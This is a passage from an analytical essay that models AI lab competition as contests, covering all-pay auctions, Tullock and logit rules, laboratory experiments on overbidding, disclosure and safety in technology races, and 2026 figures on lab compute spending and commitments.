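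A cap would also bring a second team into the model. If neither team could spend more than $40 billion, the first would spend the full $40 billion and the second would spend $25 billion. Total spending would fall only from $75 billion to $65 billion.

Naudé and Dimitri (2018) also propose a second prize, which a government could offer by promising to buy advanced AI that falls short of AGI. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests* (Naudé, Gries and Dimitri, 2024), a later version of the model, stresses this option again. Suppose the second prize is worth $40 billion and the first team's maximum chance of earning it is 50%. That adds $20 billion to the team's coefficient, so the team spends $95 billion instead of $75 billion, and its chance of building AGI rises from 37.5% to about 40%. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that a second prize would attract more competitors, but in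 their equations the team with the highest coefficient is still the only one that invests. They also concede that making AGI more likely makes public control more urgent.

The proposed tax would instead reduce research spending. The winner would pay a share of the prize equal to 1 − f, where f is the government's rating of how friendly the AGI is, from zero to one. A rating of 0.6 would mean a 40% tax, which would cut the first team's spending to $35 billion and its chance of success to about 29%. A tax of 75% or more would keep the team from investing at all. But no team in the model chooses how friendly to make its AGI, so the tax reduces research without making the result any safer. Outside the model, a tax that fell as the rating rose could reward safety work, provided the government could judge friendliness reliably and still collect from a company that had built a dangerous AGI.

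## What changes when rivals' plans are hidden and winning is partly luck?

In the all-pay auction described so far, each lab knows exactly what winning is worth to its rivals, and the lab that spends most on compute and capabilities always wins. Real labs keep their revenue forecasts and research results private, and a bigger budget doesn't guarantee a better model. Hidden information and luck both change the predicted total spending, but luck changes it more.

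### When each lab knows only its own value

In a model with two labs, each lab knows what winning is worth to itself but not to its rival. F(v) is the probability that a lab values winning at v or less, and f(v) is the corresponding density. Both labs know F. In equilibrium, the lab that values winning more spends more, so it wins.

Let b(v) be the amount that a lab with value v spends. If that lab spent b(z) instead, as though its value were z, it would win with probability F(z) and expect a profit of v × F(z) − b(z). In equilibrium it can't gain by such a pretence, so at z = v the benefit of a slightly higher bid must equal the cost:

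v × f(v) = b′(v).

A lab that gains nothing from winning spends nothing. Adding up from zero gives

b(v) = ∫ t f(t) dt = v F(v) − ∫ F(t) dt,

with both integrals running from 0 to v. The term v F(v) is what the lab expects to win, and the last integral is the profit it keeps.

If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one, the formula becomes b(v) = v²/2. If the maximum value is $100 billion instead, a lab that values winning at $20 billion spends $2 billion, one at $60 billion spends $18 billion, and one at the maximum spends $50 billion. On average, each lab spends about $17 billion, for a total of about $33 billion. The prize is worth about $67 billion on average to the lab that wins it, so the labs' combined spending averages half that value.

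The labs no longer need to randomise, because a rival that doesn't know how much a lab values winning can't predict that lab's bid and narrowly outbid it. Anyone who learned that value could predict the lab's spending exactly.

Secrecy also explains the profit. A lab that values winning at $60 billion could copy the bid of a lab that values it at $50 billion. It would then win half the time, as that lab does, and the prize would be worth $10 billion more to it, so it must expect at least $5 billion more profit. Economists call this profit an information rent.

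Secrecy makes the race more expensive in this example. If the same two labs learned each other's values before bidding, the formulas for unequal labs in the previous section would apply, and expected total spending would fall from $33 billion to about $28 billion. The labs' combined profit would still average $33 billion. Spending would fall without raising profit because the lab that values the prize less would sometimes win, whereas with secret values the lab that values it more always wins.

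Full dissipation reappears when the labs are nearly certain of each other's values. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, show this with examples in which values cluster ever more closely around the maximum. In one example, values average $90 billion out of a maximum of $100 billion, and the labs together spend 90% of what the prize is worth to the winner. As the remaining uncertainty disappears, the distribution of bids approaches the random bidding of two identical, fully informed labs. The original forecast therefore still roughly holds when labs are only slightly uncertain about an equal rival.

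### Unequal labs with secret values

Amann and Leininger also allow one lab to be stronger on average. In one of their examples, again with a maximum of $100 billion, the stronger lab's value averages about $83 billion and the weaker lab's about $67 billion. The weaker lab spends nothing if its value turns out to be below $37.5 billion, which happens 14% of the time.

When the weaker lab does compete, it bids more than the stronger lab would at the same value. Their equations imply that at a value of $60 billion, the weaker lab spends about $14 billion and the stronger one only about $3 billion. The weaker lab expects to face a rival that values the prize highly, so a small bid would almost never win. The prize can therefore go to the lab that values it less, even though neither lab bids at random.

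Kirkegaard found that a gap between the labs can raise total spending when their values are secret, even though it lowers spending when the values are known. Suppose each lab's value is secret and uniformly distributed between zero and $100 billion. If one lab's maximum doubles to $200 billion, expected total spending rises from $33 billion to $43 billion by Kirkegaard's formulas. If both values were known to be $100 billion, doubling one of them would lower the expected total from $100 billion to $75 billion. With secret uniform values, raising one lab's maximum starts to reduce the total only when that maximum is about 12 times the other's.

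The reversal for small differences holds with any amount of uncertainty, however small, as long as any value down to zero remains possible. Expecting a slight lead to calm the race therefore means assuming that labs know each other's values precisely, which seems unlikely.

### Letting the smaller budget win

In the Tullock game, a lab's chance of winning is proportional to its bid raised to the power R, so the smaller bidder can win. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, reviews a way to derive this rule in which each lab's result is its bid multiplied by a random factor from a particular distribution, and the best result wins. The more the random factors vary, the lower R is.

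With n identical labs and a prize worth v, a lab adds to its budget until another dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. When all the labs spend the same amount x, that condition is

R × (n − 1)/n² × v/x = 1, so x = R(n − 1)v/n².

Total spending is therefore R × (n − 1)/n × v, or (n − 1)/n of the prize when R is 1. Three labs competing for $90 billion would each spend $20 billion, win a third of the time and make an average profit of $10 billion. If two of them merged, total spending would fall from $60 billion to $45 billion, whereas in the all-pay auction a merger leaves the average total unchanged.

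In *The theory of contests*, Corchón points out that the winning probabilities can also represent shares of the prize. The calculation is the same if three labs divide a $90 billion market in proportion to some power of their spending. This reading suits an industry where the second- and third-best models also attract customers.

Total spending can equal the full value of the prize even when winning is partly luck. With two labs, this happens at R = 2, where a lab that outspends its rival by 10% wins only about 55% of the time. Baye and colleagues show that total spending still averages the full value of the prize at higher values of R, where the labs randomise how much they spend.

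The Tullock rule depends on the ratio between budgets. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative, the logit form, that depends on the difference:

p1 = 1/(1 + e^(−m(x1 − x2))).

Here m measures how decisive spending is. Under this rule, spending $2 billion against a rival's $1 billion gives the same advantage as spending $41 billion against $40 billion. Under Tullock's rule with R equal to 1, the lab spending $2 billion wins 67% of the time, and the lab spending $41 billion wins about 51% of the time.

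The logit form can also reduce spending to zero. When the prize is worth $90 billion, an extra billion pays for itself only if it raises the chance of winning by at least 1.1 percentage points. If spending is never that effective, no lab spends anything. This can't happen under Tullock's rule, because if its rivals spent nothing, a lab could win the prize by spending a single dollar.

*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) finds that when luck matters less, there are equilibria in which a stronger contender spends a fixed amount while a weaker one either stays out or tries to outbid it. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the contest approaches the all-pay auction. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2024) extends the analysis to more contenders and shows that at most one spends anything when luck plays a large or moderate part.

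For identical labs and a $90 billion prize, the rules predict these totals for compute and capability spending:

| How the winner is chosen | Chance of beating one rival with half the budget | Two labs ($bn) | Three labs ($bn) | Five labs ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit form, where an extra $1bn never adds more than 1.1 points | Depends on the amounts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tullock, R = 0.5 | 59% | 23 | 30 | 36 |
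| Tullock, R = 1 | 67% | 45 | 60 | 72 |
| Tullock, R = 1.25 | 70% | 56 | 75 | 90 |
| All-pay auction | 100% | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Forecasts of total spending for the same prize can thus range from zero to $90 billion. Luck also makes total spending depend on the number of labs. Under Tullock's rule with R equal to 1, going from two labs to five raises it by $27 billion.

Secret values have a similar effect on the all-pay result. If values are uniformly distributed and the highest bid always wins, n labs together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's average value to the winner, the same share as in the Tullock game with R equal to 1.

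### How decisive is compute?

The choice between a ratio and a difference depends on how spending turns into capability. If each doubling of compute adds about the same amount to a model's capability, the capability gap between two labs depends on the ratio of their budgets. Jia and colleagues note that applying the logit form to the logarithm of spending gives the Tullock form. Tullock's rule is therefore the more natural choice for training compute, though that doesn't determine the value of R.

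*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that company-specific advantages other than compute, such as better data or engineering, account for 14–18% of the difference in performance between models. At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period in the data, and this growth contributed more to improvement than any other source.

The 5,000-fold growth in compute is weak support for the all-pay auction because it happened over years, whereas labs in a race compete at the same time. An increase that large will outweigh any difference in engineering skill, but a lab with 20% more compute than its closest rival could easily lose if that rival has better data or a good idea.

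The top of the rankings is crowded. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 22 points separated the first and fourth companies in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote between models' answers. By the standard conversion for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader's answer to the fourth company's only about 53% of the time.

Leads are also short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its index of model capabilities for roughly a year after March 2023, and that no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

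Short leads are weaker evidence of luck than they appear, because labs release models at different times. The newest model could take the lead each time even if compute alone determined quality. But short leads do affect the size of the prize. If leads last seven weeks, each is worth only what a lab can earn or secure in that time, unless one of them turns out to be permanent.

Some gaps are more stable. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. Chinese labs have had fewer advanced chips, though that may not be the whole explanation. If large differences in compute usually decide the outcome and small ones often don't, Tullock's rule with a moderate R would fit better than the all-pay auction.

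Even so, full dissipation can't be ruled out. With three labs, total spending is two thirds of the prize at R = 1 and the whole prize at R = 1.5, a difference of $30 billion on a $90 billion prize. But the odds differ only slightly. In the table's test, a lab would beat a rival with half its budget 67% of the time at R = 1 and 74% of the time at R = 1.5. Seventeen changes of lead are far too few to tell these apart, even if the labs' budgets for each model were public.

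### When disclosure makes a race safer

Hidden information also affects how much safety competitors give up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that are developing a dangerous technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. Their resources are fixed, so they don't choose how much to spend. Each state chooses a level of safety between zero and one, and every unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit.

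A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and the logit rule turns the two performances into each state's chance of winning. The winner deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to both states, while success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η measures enmity, or how much a state minds its rival's success.

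Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases. In one, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and both choose the same safety level. In another, each state knows only its own capability, and weaker states cut safety more. The danger then comes mainly from races between two weak states, because one of them has to win.

If capabilities are public, the gap in capability between the states determines how much safety each chooses. Without luck, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity (η), up to a maximum of one, and the laggard's is (1 − η) times the leader's. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With a gap of 0.09, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The leader chooses a safety level of one, which removes the risk, only if the gap is at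 least 0.9.

Making capabilities public therefore leads states to compete less if they discover a wide gap, but to cut safety sharply if they discover they are close. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, disclosure lowers the risk of disaster when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6, and raises it when m is higher. When m is about 6, a state that is tied with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of the safety scale.

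When luck keeps a small lead from deciding the race, two evenly matched states that can see each other are less tempted to take risks, and both become much more careful. Weak states adjust more slowly under secrecy. A race in which states don't know their own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each privately knows its own, because a state that doesn't know it is weak has less reason to gamble.

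The historical cases offer only loose support. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race between rivals with hidden capabilities, which credible disclosure might have prevented. They treat the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as the opposite case, in which a public demonstration set off a race between close rivals. But both cases involve the same two governments at about the same time, and American officials could hardly have reacted to the two programmes separately.

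Publishing capabilities is riskier when AI labs are closely ranked and safer when luck plays a large role in who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become less dependent on luck as the technology matures, so publishing could reduce risk early on and increase it near the end. Commercial rivals may also mind each other's success less than hostile states do, and lower enmity leads to more safety in all three cases.

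The risk is greater if the loser can also cause a disaster. When both states test the technology, each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness, and both choose less safety if enmity is high. This version is closer to the situation among AI labs, because the labs that come second and third also train and release powerful models.

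## Do people bid as the theory says?

All the forecasts so far assume that bidders play the equilibrium. Economists have tested this in the laboratory, mostly by giving students some money and letting them bid it for a small prize. In theory, equal bidders together spend 100% of the prize on average. Pairs of students come close to that, but larger groups usually spend more. With four or more bidders, the excess is large at first and shrinks with practice.

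### Pairs and larger groups

Davis and Reilly (1998), in *Do too many cooks always spoil the stew?*, ran one of the first of these experiments. Each group had five students, and a die roll in every round decided which one sat out while the other four bid for a prize of 200 cents. According to Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), in *All-pay auctions*, the four bidders together paid 470 cents.

Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, doubted that design because a shortage of cash could have distorted the bids and because the theory allows many equilibria with four bidders. They used pairs instead, for which the theory allows only one equilibrium. Fifty students in Amsterdam played 30 rounds, each time against a new opponent. In each round, each student received 15 points and could bid them for a prize of 13 points. A pair's bids averaged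 11.92 points in total, almost exactly the 12 points that the theory predicts when bids must be whole numbers.

Potters and colleagues also ran a version in which each student's chance of winning was proportional to the bid, which is Tullock's game with R equal to 1. The equilibrium total is 6 points, but the students spent 10.1, and still spent 9 in the last ten rounds. In theory, luck should have halved their spending, but it reduced spending by only about 15%. The previous section's forecasts may therefore exaggerate how much luck would restrain AI labs.

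Gneezy and Smorodinsky had groups of 4, 8 and 12 students bid for 100 points, worth about $1.35, in each of ten rounds. Total bids exceeded the prize in 141 of 150 rounds, whereas in equilibrium this should happen about half the time. The average winning bid was between 87 and 95 points, depending on group size, compared with 52 to 57 in equilibrium. Of the 120 students, 102 lost money and four made a profit, the largest of which was 19 points over the ten rounds.

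Lugovskyy, Puzzello and Tucker (2008), in *An experimental investigation of overdissipation in the all pay auction*, gave groups of four much more practice, with 60 rounds in one session. Some students stayed in the same group, and others changed groups after every round. Ernst and Thöni (2013), in *Bimodal Bidding in Experimental All-Pay Auctions*, studied groups of two and three, and in one version showed participants all earlier bids in their group.

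| Experiment | Bidders | Rounds | Total bids as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potters and colleagues | 2 | 30 | 92% |
| Ernst and Thöni, earlier bids shown | 2 | 10 | 84% |
| Ernst and Thöni, earlier bids shown | 3 | 10 | 111% |
| Davis and Reilly | 4 | 15 | 235% |
| Gneezy and Smorodinsky | 4 | 10 | 250%, falling to just over 200% |
| Gneezy and Smorodinsky | 12 | 10 | 490%, falling to 240% |
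| Lugovskyy and colleagues, same group | 4 | 60 | 177%, falling to 116% |
| Lugovskyy and colleagues, changing groups | 4 | 60 | 215%, falling to 125% |

The figures for Lugovskyy and colleagues compare the first ten rounds with the last ten, while those for Gneezy and Smorodinsky compare only the first round with the last.

### What practice changes

Practice helps, mainly because people learn to stay out. In the groups of twelve, the share of students bidding five points or less rose from about 35% in the first round to about 70% by the fifth, and stayed there. The average bid among the rest hardly changed. By the last round, an average of three to five students were still bidding, whether the group had four members or twelve, which is why the totals ended up so similar. If companies learn in the same way, total spending will fall because some give up, while the rest bid as much as before.

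Staying in the same group might also have helped students work together to keep bids low. Lugovskyy and colleagues treat a bid of zero as an attempt to do this, and find that 81% of students in fixed groups bid zero at least five times, against 69% in changing groups. Some bid zero several rounds in a row, then gave up when the others didn't follow. But students could also have bid zero because they were tired of losing, so these bids are rather weak evidence of attempted collusion. Either way, the fixed groups spent significantly less than the changing groups only in the first ten rounds.

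Overbidding disappeared in only one version of the experiment. Lugovskyy and colleagues suspected that students who had come to take part in an auction felt awkward about bidding nothing. They therefore lowered the whole bidding scale by 1,000, the value of the prize, so that the lowest possible bid was −1,000 and paid the bidder 1,000. Although this doesn't change the strategy, the share of bids at the minimum rose from 31% to 44%, and by the last ten rounds the groups were spending what the equilibrium predicts. Some of the overbidding in the other experiments may therefore come from students wanting something to do. A company's board has other uses for its money, so it is less likely to overbid for this reason.

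### Very low bids and very high ones

Average bids can match the theory even when hardly anyone bids as it predicts. In theory, two equal bidders should each choose every amount up to the value of the prize equally often. Potters and colleagues could reject that pattern for 43 of their 50 students. In Ernst and Thöni's experiment, most bids were either very low or close to the full value of the prize. This was true of pairs and groups of three, whether or not bidders saw one another's bids.

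Few students made the bid that was most profitable against such opponents. Ernst and Thöni calculate that this bid was about 6% of the prize in pairs and 13% in groups of three, just enough to beat the students who bid very little.

Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and dropouts in optimal organizations*, found a similar split among people who differed in ability and knew only their own. In equilibrium, effort rises smoothly with ability. Average effort fitted the theory, but people with low ability did little or nothing and people with high ability worked harder than predicted. *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents* also reports that only bidders with higher values tended to overbid in earlier experiments with private values.

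The theory predicts unequal budgets, but real people split even more sharply between high and low bids, for reasons other than equilibrium play. A few enormous budgets and several tiny ones would therefore not show that AI labs were playing the equilibrium.

### Mistakes, risk and the enjoyment of winning

The simplest explanation for overbidding is that people make mistakes. *Rent Seeking with Bounded Rationality* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) models bidders who choose profitable bids more often than unprofitable ones, but not always. Errors matter more in larger groups. If people picked bids at random between zero and the value of the prize, each would bid half that value on average. Together, two such bidders would spend an average of 100% of the prize's value, four would spend 200% and twelve would spend 600%.

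Pairs of bidders spend about as much as the theory predicts, but this is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, since two people bidding at random would spend the same total as two who had solved the game. Potters and colleagues make this point and use it to explain why their students overbid only when winning depended on luck. In that version the equilibrium bid is low, so there is more room to bid above it.

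Errors explain bids in the early rounds better than in the later ones. Gneezy and Smorodinsky find that the model of Anderson and colleagues fits the first round if errors are fairly large. But the model predicts that larger groups will keep spending more than smaller ones, and by the tenth round they no longer did. Ernst and Thöni add that errors would spread bids more evenly over the range rather than produce a cluster near the top.

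A general taste for risk doesn't explain the bids that Gneezy and Smorodinsky observed either. Students would have to value an even chance of 50 or 100 points, which is worth 75 on average, as highly as a guaranteed 92 points or more.

Ernst and Thöni get a better fit from prospect theory, a model of choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this model people judge results as gains or losses, and each extra point matters less than the one before. A gain of x feels like x^α, and a loss of x feels like λx^α. With two bidders, a bid of b, measured as a fraction of the prize, must then feel as good on average as bidding nothing:

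F(b) × (1 − b)^α = (1 − F(b)) × λb^α.

If α and λ both equal one, this gives the usual result, F(b) = b. Ernst and Thöni estimate α at about 0.30 and λ at about 0.87. A loss of 90 points then feels only about twice as bad as a loss of 10, so someone who risks losing at all may as well bid enough to have a good chance of winning. With these values, the formula puts 31% of bids in the lowest tenth of the range and 37% in the highest tenth, compared with 10% in each under the usual theory.

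Researchers still disagree about the cause of the split. Müller and Schotter attribute the split in their data to loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (λ above one). Ernst and Thöni estimate λ at slightly below one and find that the two clusters arise because each extra point matters less than the last. They suspect that λ is low because people enjoy winning, but they can't distinguish this from indifference to losing with their data.

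*Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents* proposes regret as another cause of overbidding. Someone who narrowly loses may wish they had bid more, so what bidders learn about their rivals' bids can affect what they do next. People also overbid when they bid time instead of money. In *Contests with money and time* (2018), people who had to sit in a laboratory doing nothing could bid extra waiting time for the chance to leave early, and on average they ended up worse off.

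### When bidders can keep raising

In all these experiments, bidders committed to one bid per round without seeing their rivals' bids. Open bidding can be more dangerous. In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik described a game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Suppose the leading bid is $1 and the other bidder has offered 95 cents. Stopping would cost that bidder 95 cents, while winning with a bid of $1.05 would cost only 5 cents overall, so raising the bid looks worthwhile. The first bidder then faces the same choice, with a dollar to lose. Shubik reported that the two bidders often paid between three and five dollars in total.

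Neither bidder has to be confused at any step. A bidder who stops still loses the money already offered, so only the extra cost of the next bid should matter. Bidding again makes sense if the other bidder seems likely enough to stop, but both bidders may think this about each other.

Penny auction websites use a similar rule. Each bid costs a nonrefundable fee, raises the price slightly and restarts a countdown. The last bidder when time runs out can buy the item at the final price. In *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (2016), the economist Ned Augenblick studied 166,000 of these auctions. In equilibrium, a bid should bring no profit or loss on average, but the auctioneers' profit margins averaged more than 50%. Augenblick attributes this to the sunk-cost fallacy, the habit of carrying on because of what one has already spent. Players learned to avoid it, but slowly.

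These bidders were customers spending their own money, so the evidence is harder to dismiss than classroom results. The rules are also closer to those of an AI race, where a lab can see a rival's new data centre and order a bigger one. But a lab that stops still has its chips and models, so it has less reason to keep going than the losing bidder for Shubik's dollar, who gets nothing for the money bid.

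### From students to companies

In the laboratory experiments the prize was never worth more than about $2, so even a little enjoyment of winning could affect bids. If a bidder values that enjoyment at 50 cents, a one-dollar prize is worth $1.50 to them. The same 50 cents is negligible next to $90 billion. Enjoyment of winning can noticeably raise an AI lab's spending only if it grows with the stakes, as it might for a founder who cares a great deal about building AGI first.

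A lab also has analysts and a board that can review its forecasts. This should prevent some of the cruder mistakes, such as bidding more than the prize is worth, which a few students were still doing after 50 rounds. Lenders can also refuse to finance another attempt. But lab managers mostly bid with investors' money, just as the students mostly bid with money the experimenter had just given them. If a failed bid leaves a manager little worse off than a cautious bid would have, an all-or-nothing budget is attractive even without the effects that prospect theory describes.

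In 1971, three engineers at an oil company argued that their industry had paid too much for drilling rights, because the company that wins is usually the one with the most optimistic estimate of the oil. A more cynical reading is that companies complain of overpaying so that their rivals will bid less next time. But the engineers' argument also applies to AI, because nobody knows what winning is worth. The lab that overestimates it most will tend to spend the most, even if its board reads the forecasts carefully.

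Labs also get far less practice than the students did. The students in New Zealand played sixty rounds in an hour and a half, always for the same prize, and saw every bid afterwards. A lab that makes one very large commitment a year would need decades to play that many rounds, and the prize and the rivals would keep changing. If three or four labs bid like the experienced students in groups of four, they would spend between $104 billion and $112 billion on a $90 billion prize. If they bid like beginners, they would spend between about $160 billion and $190 billion. I would put little weight on the exact amounts, but they suggest that total spending could exceed the equilibrium prediction.

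## Does the spending of real labs fit the model?

Students in the experiments lost whatever they bid, but a lab that buys chips still owns them if a rival wins. It may also have bought them with borrowed money, and it can earn a large income in second place. In an all-pay auction, a bid is the amount the bidder stands to lose, so the compute spending in company accounts doesn't directly measure a lab's bid.

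### Money spent and money promised

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up capital spending from the quarterly reports of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. From July to September 2026, the four companies spent more than $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, 84% more than a year earlier. Their total since January was over $515 billion, and they expect to reach $720–740 billion by the end of the year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 figure for five companies at up to $828 billion. Some of this money has little to do with AI. For example, of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent that quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business.

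The companies have promised far more than they have spent. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), counts more than $3 trillion in future commitments by the same four companies and Oracle. Alphabet, Google's parent, accounts for over $1 trillion of that. Meta has promised more than $800 billion, slightly less than half of it rent, payable over up to 30 years, on data centres whose leases haven't started.

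The November 10 version of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public lists $900.9 billion in committed purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of this falls after 2030. At an interest rate of 8%, a dollar due in 2038 costs about 40 cents today, so the total overstates the burden.

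The next year looks more demanding. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion for July to September. At that rate it would take in $68 billion over a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion it has promised to pay in the twelve months from October 2026. It needs to grow or borrow to make those payments.

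| Company | Amount ($bn) | Spent or promised | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | over 210 | Spent | July to September 2026 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | over 515 | Spent | January to September 2026 |
| Alphabet, purchases | 924 | Promised | Several years |
| Alphabet, leases not yet started and other obligations | 152 | Promised | Several years |
| Anthropic, total | 900.9 | Promised | To 2045 |
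| Anthropic, part falling before the end of 2030 | 451.6 | Promised | To December 2030 |
| Anthropic, part due within a year | 70.7 | Promised | To September 2027 |

Adding these rows together would count some of the same chips twice. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Those companies will spend much of that money on data centres and chips, and record that spending in their own accounts.

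A promise counts as a bid only if the lab has to pay even after falling behind. The $276.2 billion owed to the three cloud companies meets this test, because once they deliver the capacity, Anthropic must pay for it whether or not it uses it. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of an earlier, slightly smaller total came with conditions or termination rights. A contract that a lab can cancel once it is losing is closer to an option than to a bid.

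### Chips that keep some of their value

Suppose a lab can recover a share s of what it spends on compute, by selling the chips or by using them to serve customers it would have whether it won or lost. If it spends x, it loses only (1 − s)x. It therefore faces the same choice as a lab in the original auction that spends (1 − s)x. The labs' combined net loss still averages v, the value of the prize, but their gross spending averages

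v/(1 − s).

If the prize is worth $90 billion and labs recover half of what they spend, they spend $180 billion on average.

Google's accounts suggest that s could be fairly high. In the latest quarter, about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. If the data centres last 20 years on average and each asset loses value evenly over its life, about 62% of the original value is left after three years. With s at 60%, labs competing for a $90 billion prize would spend $225 billion.

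Book value can be a poor guide to a used chip's resale price, though. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that a data centre's economic life may be shorter than the life of its financing if new generations of chips arrive quickly or demand moves elsewhere. It draws a comparison with the fibre-optic networks that telecoms companies overbuilt in the early 2000s, which eventually proved useful, but too late for many of those who had financed them.

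The share of its spending that a lab can recover also depends on how other labs are doing. A single failing lab could sell its chips to its rivals, but if AI revenue disappoints everywhere, many companies will want to sell at once. Suppose labs spend $225 billion expecting to recover 60% but recover only 30%. They lose $157.5 billion in a race for a $90 billion prize, although none of them bid more than they would in equilibrium.

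### When someone else carries the loss

Outside money can have the same effect on a lab's incentives as resale value. If investors or suppliers bear a third of a lab's costs whatever happens, each dollar of compute costs the lab only 67 cents. Gross spending on a $90 billion prize then rises to $135 billion, of which the labs pay $90 billion and the outsiders $45 billion.

An ordinary loan has a weaker effect, because a lab that wins will repay it. Take two equal labs, and suppose that the winner repays in full while the loser defaults on a third of what it spent. Each lab must again break even at every level of spending:

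F(x) × (v − x) = (1 − F(x)) × (2/3)x.

Solving for F(x) and averaging gives total spending of about $102 billion, only $12 billion above the usual figure. If lenders foresee the defaults and charge enough interest to break even, the total falls back to $90 billion. Outside finance therefore raises spending only if lenders underestimate the risk or have some other reason to lend.

Suppliers have another reason to fund labs. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, describes a practice called circular financing in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. Chipmakers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI labs or smaller cloud providers, which agree in return to buy from them for years. Suppose a cloud company lends a lab $10 billion, and the lab spends it all on computing that costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. If the lab goes bankrupt and repays nothing,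 the cloud company loses $6 billion, whereas a bank would have lost $10 billion. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a conventional venture investor would press a lab to keep its infrastructure costs down. An investor that sells the infrastructure has much less reason to do so.

Amazon both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing capacity. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors find that Amazon's accounts include $8.0 billion of loans convertible into Anthropic shares, and a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. The Vietnamese site index.vn reports that Amazon invested a further $5 billion and that Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. The two investments would cover at most 13% of that spending. Circular finance may have made Anthropic more willing to spend,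 but most of the money will have to come from elsewhere.

Some of the money may come from lenders. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported debt deal of about $36 billion, in which a separate company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chip supplier Broadcom would support the chips' resale value for the safest class of lenders, so it would bear part of the risk of falling chip prices. New shareholders could provide more. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would bring in $56–63 billion before fees. That is less than the commitments due within a year.

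The cloud companies are also running short of spare cash. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift from cash flow to debt in paying for AI. By Fitzgerald's count, the cash that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had left after investment fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the latest quarter it was negative for all but Microsoft.

### Prizes for second and third place

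In the original auction the losers get nothing, but AI companies that come second or third still have customers. Suppose there are as many prizes as equal labs. A lab that spends nothing then still collects the last prize, so competition can't push its expected profit any lower than that. Expected total spending is

(v1 + v2 + … + vn) − n × vn,

where v1 is the largest prize and vn the smallest.

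With three labs and prizes of $60 billion, $30 billion and zero, the labs spend $90 billion in total, the same as if one lab won everything. If the prizes are instead $40 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion, the sum is still $90 billion, but each lab gets at least $20 billion however little it spends, and together they spend only $30 billion. If the labs recover 60% of their spending, the two totals become $225 billion and $75 billion.

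One more competitor can eliminate the saving. If a fourth equal lab joins and there are still only three prizes, one lab wins nothing. All four labs then expect zero profit, and total net spending rises from $30 billion back to $90 billion.

Anthropic's revenue shows that at least one lab without a cloud business of its own can earn a lot while it is still bidding. But the last prize is what a lab would earn if it stopped bidding, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a lab without enough capacity could lose its customers to competitors. If losing customers cut the last prize from $20 billion to $5 billion, the three labs would spend $60 billion instead of $30 billion.

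Fitzgerald also counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it presents its results. In the latest count, Amazon and Google never mentioned it. Amazon talked about cloud revenue, which several companies can earn at once. This suggests prizes closer to 40, 30 and 20 than to 90, 0 and 0. The evidence is weak because shareholders mostly ask about next year's revenue, whatever the executives hope to build.

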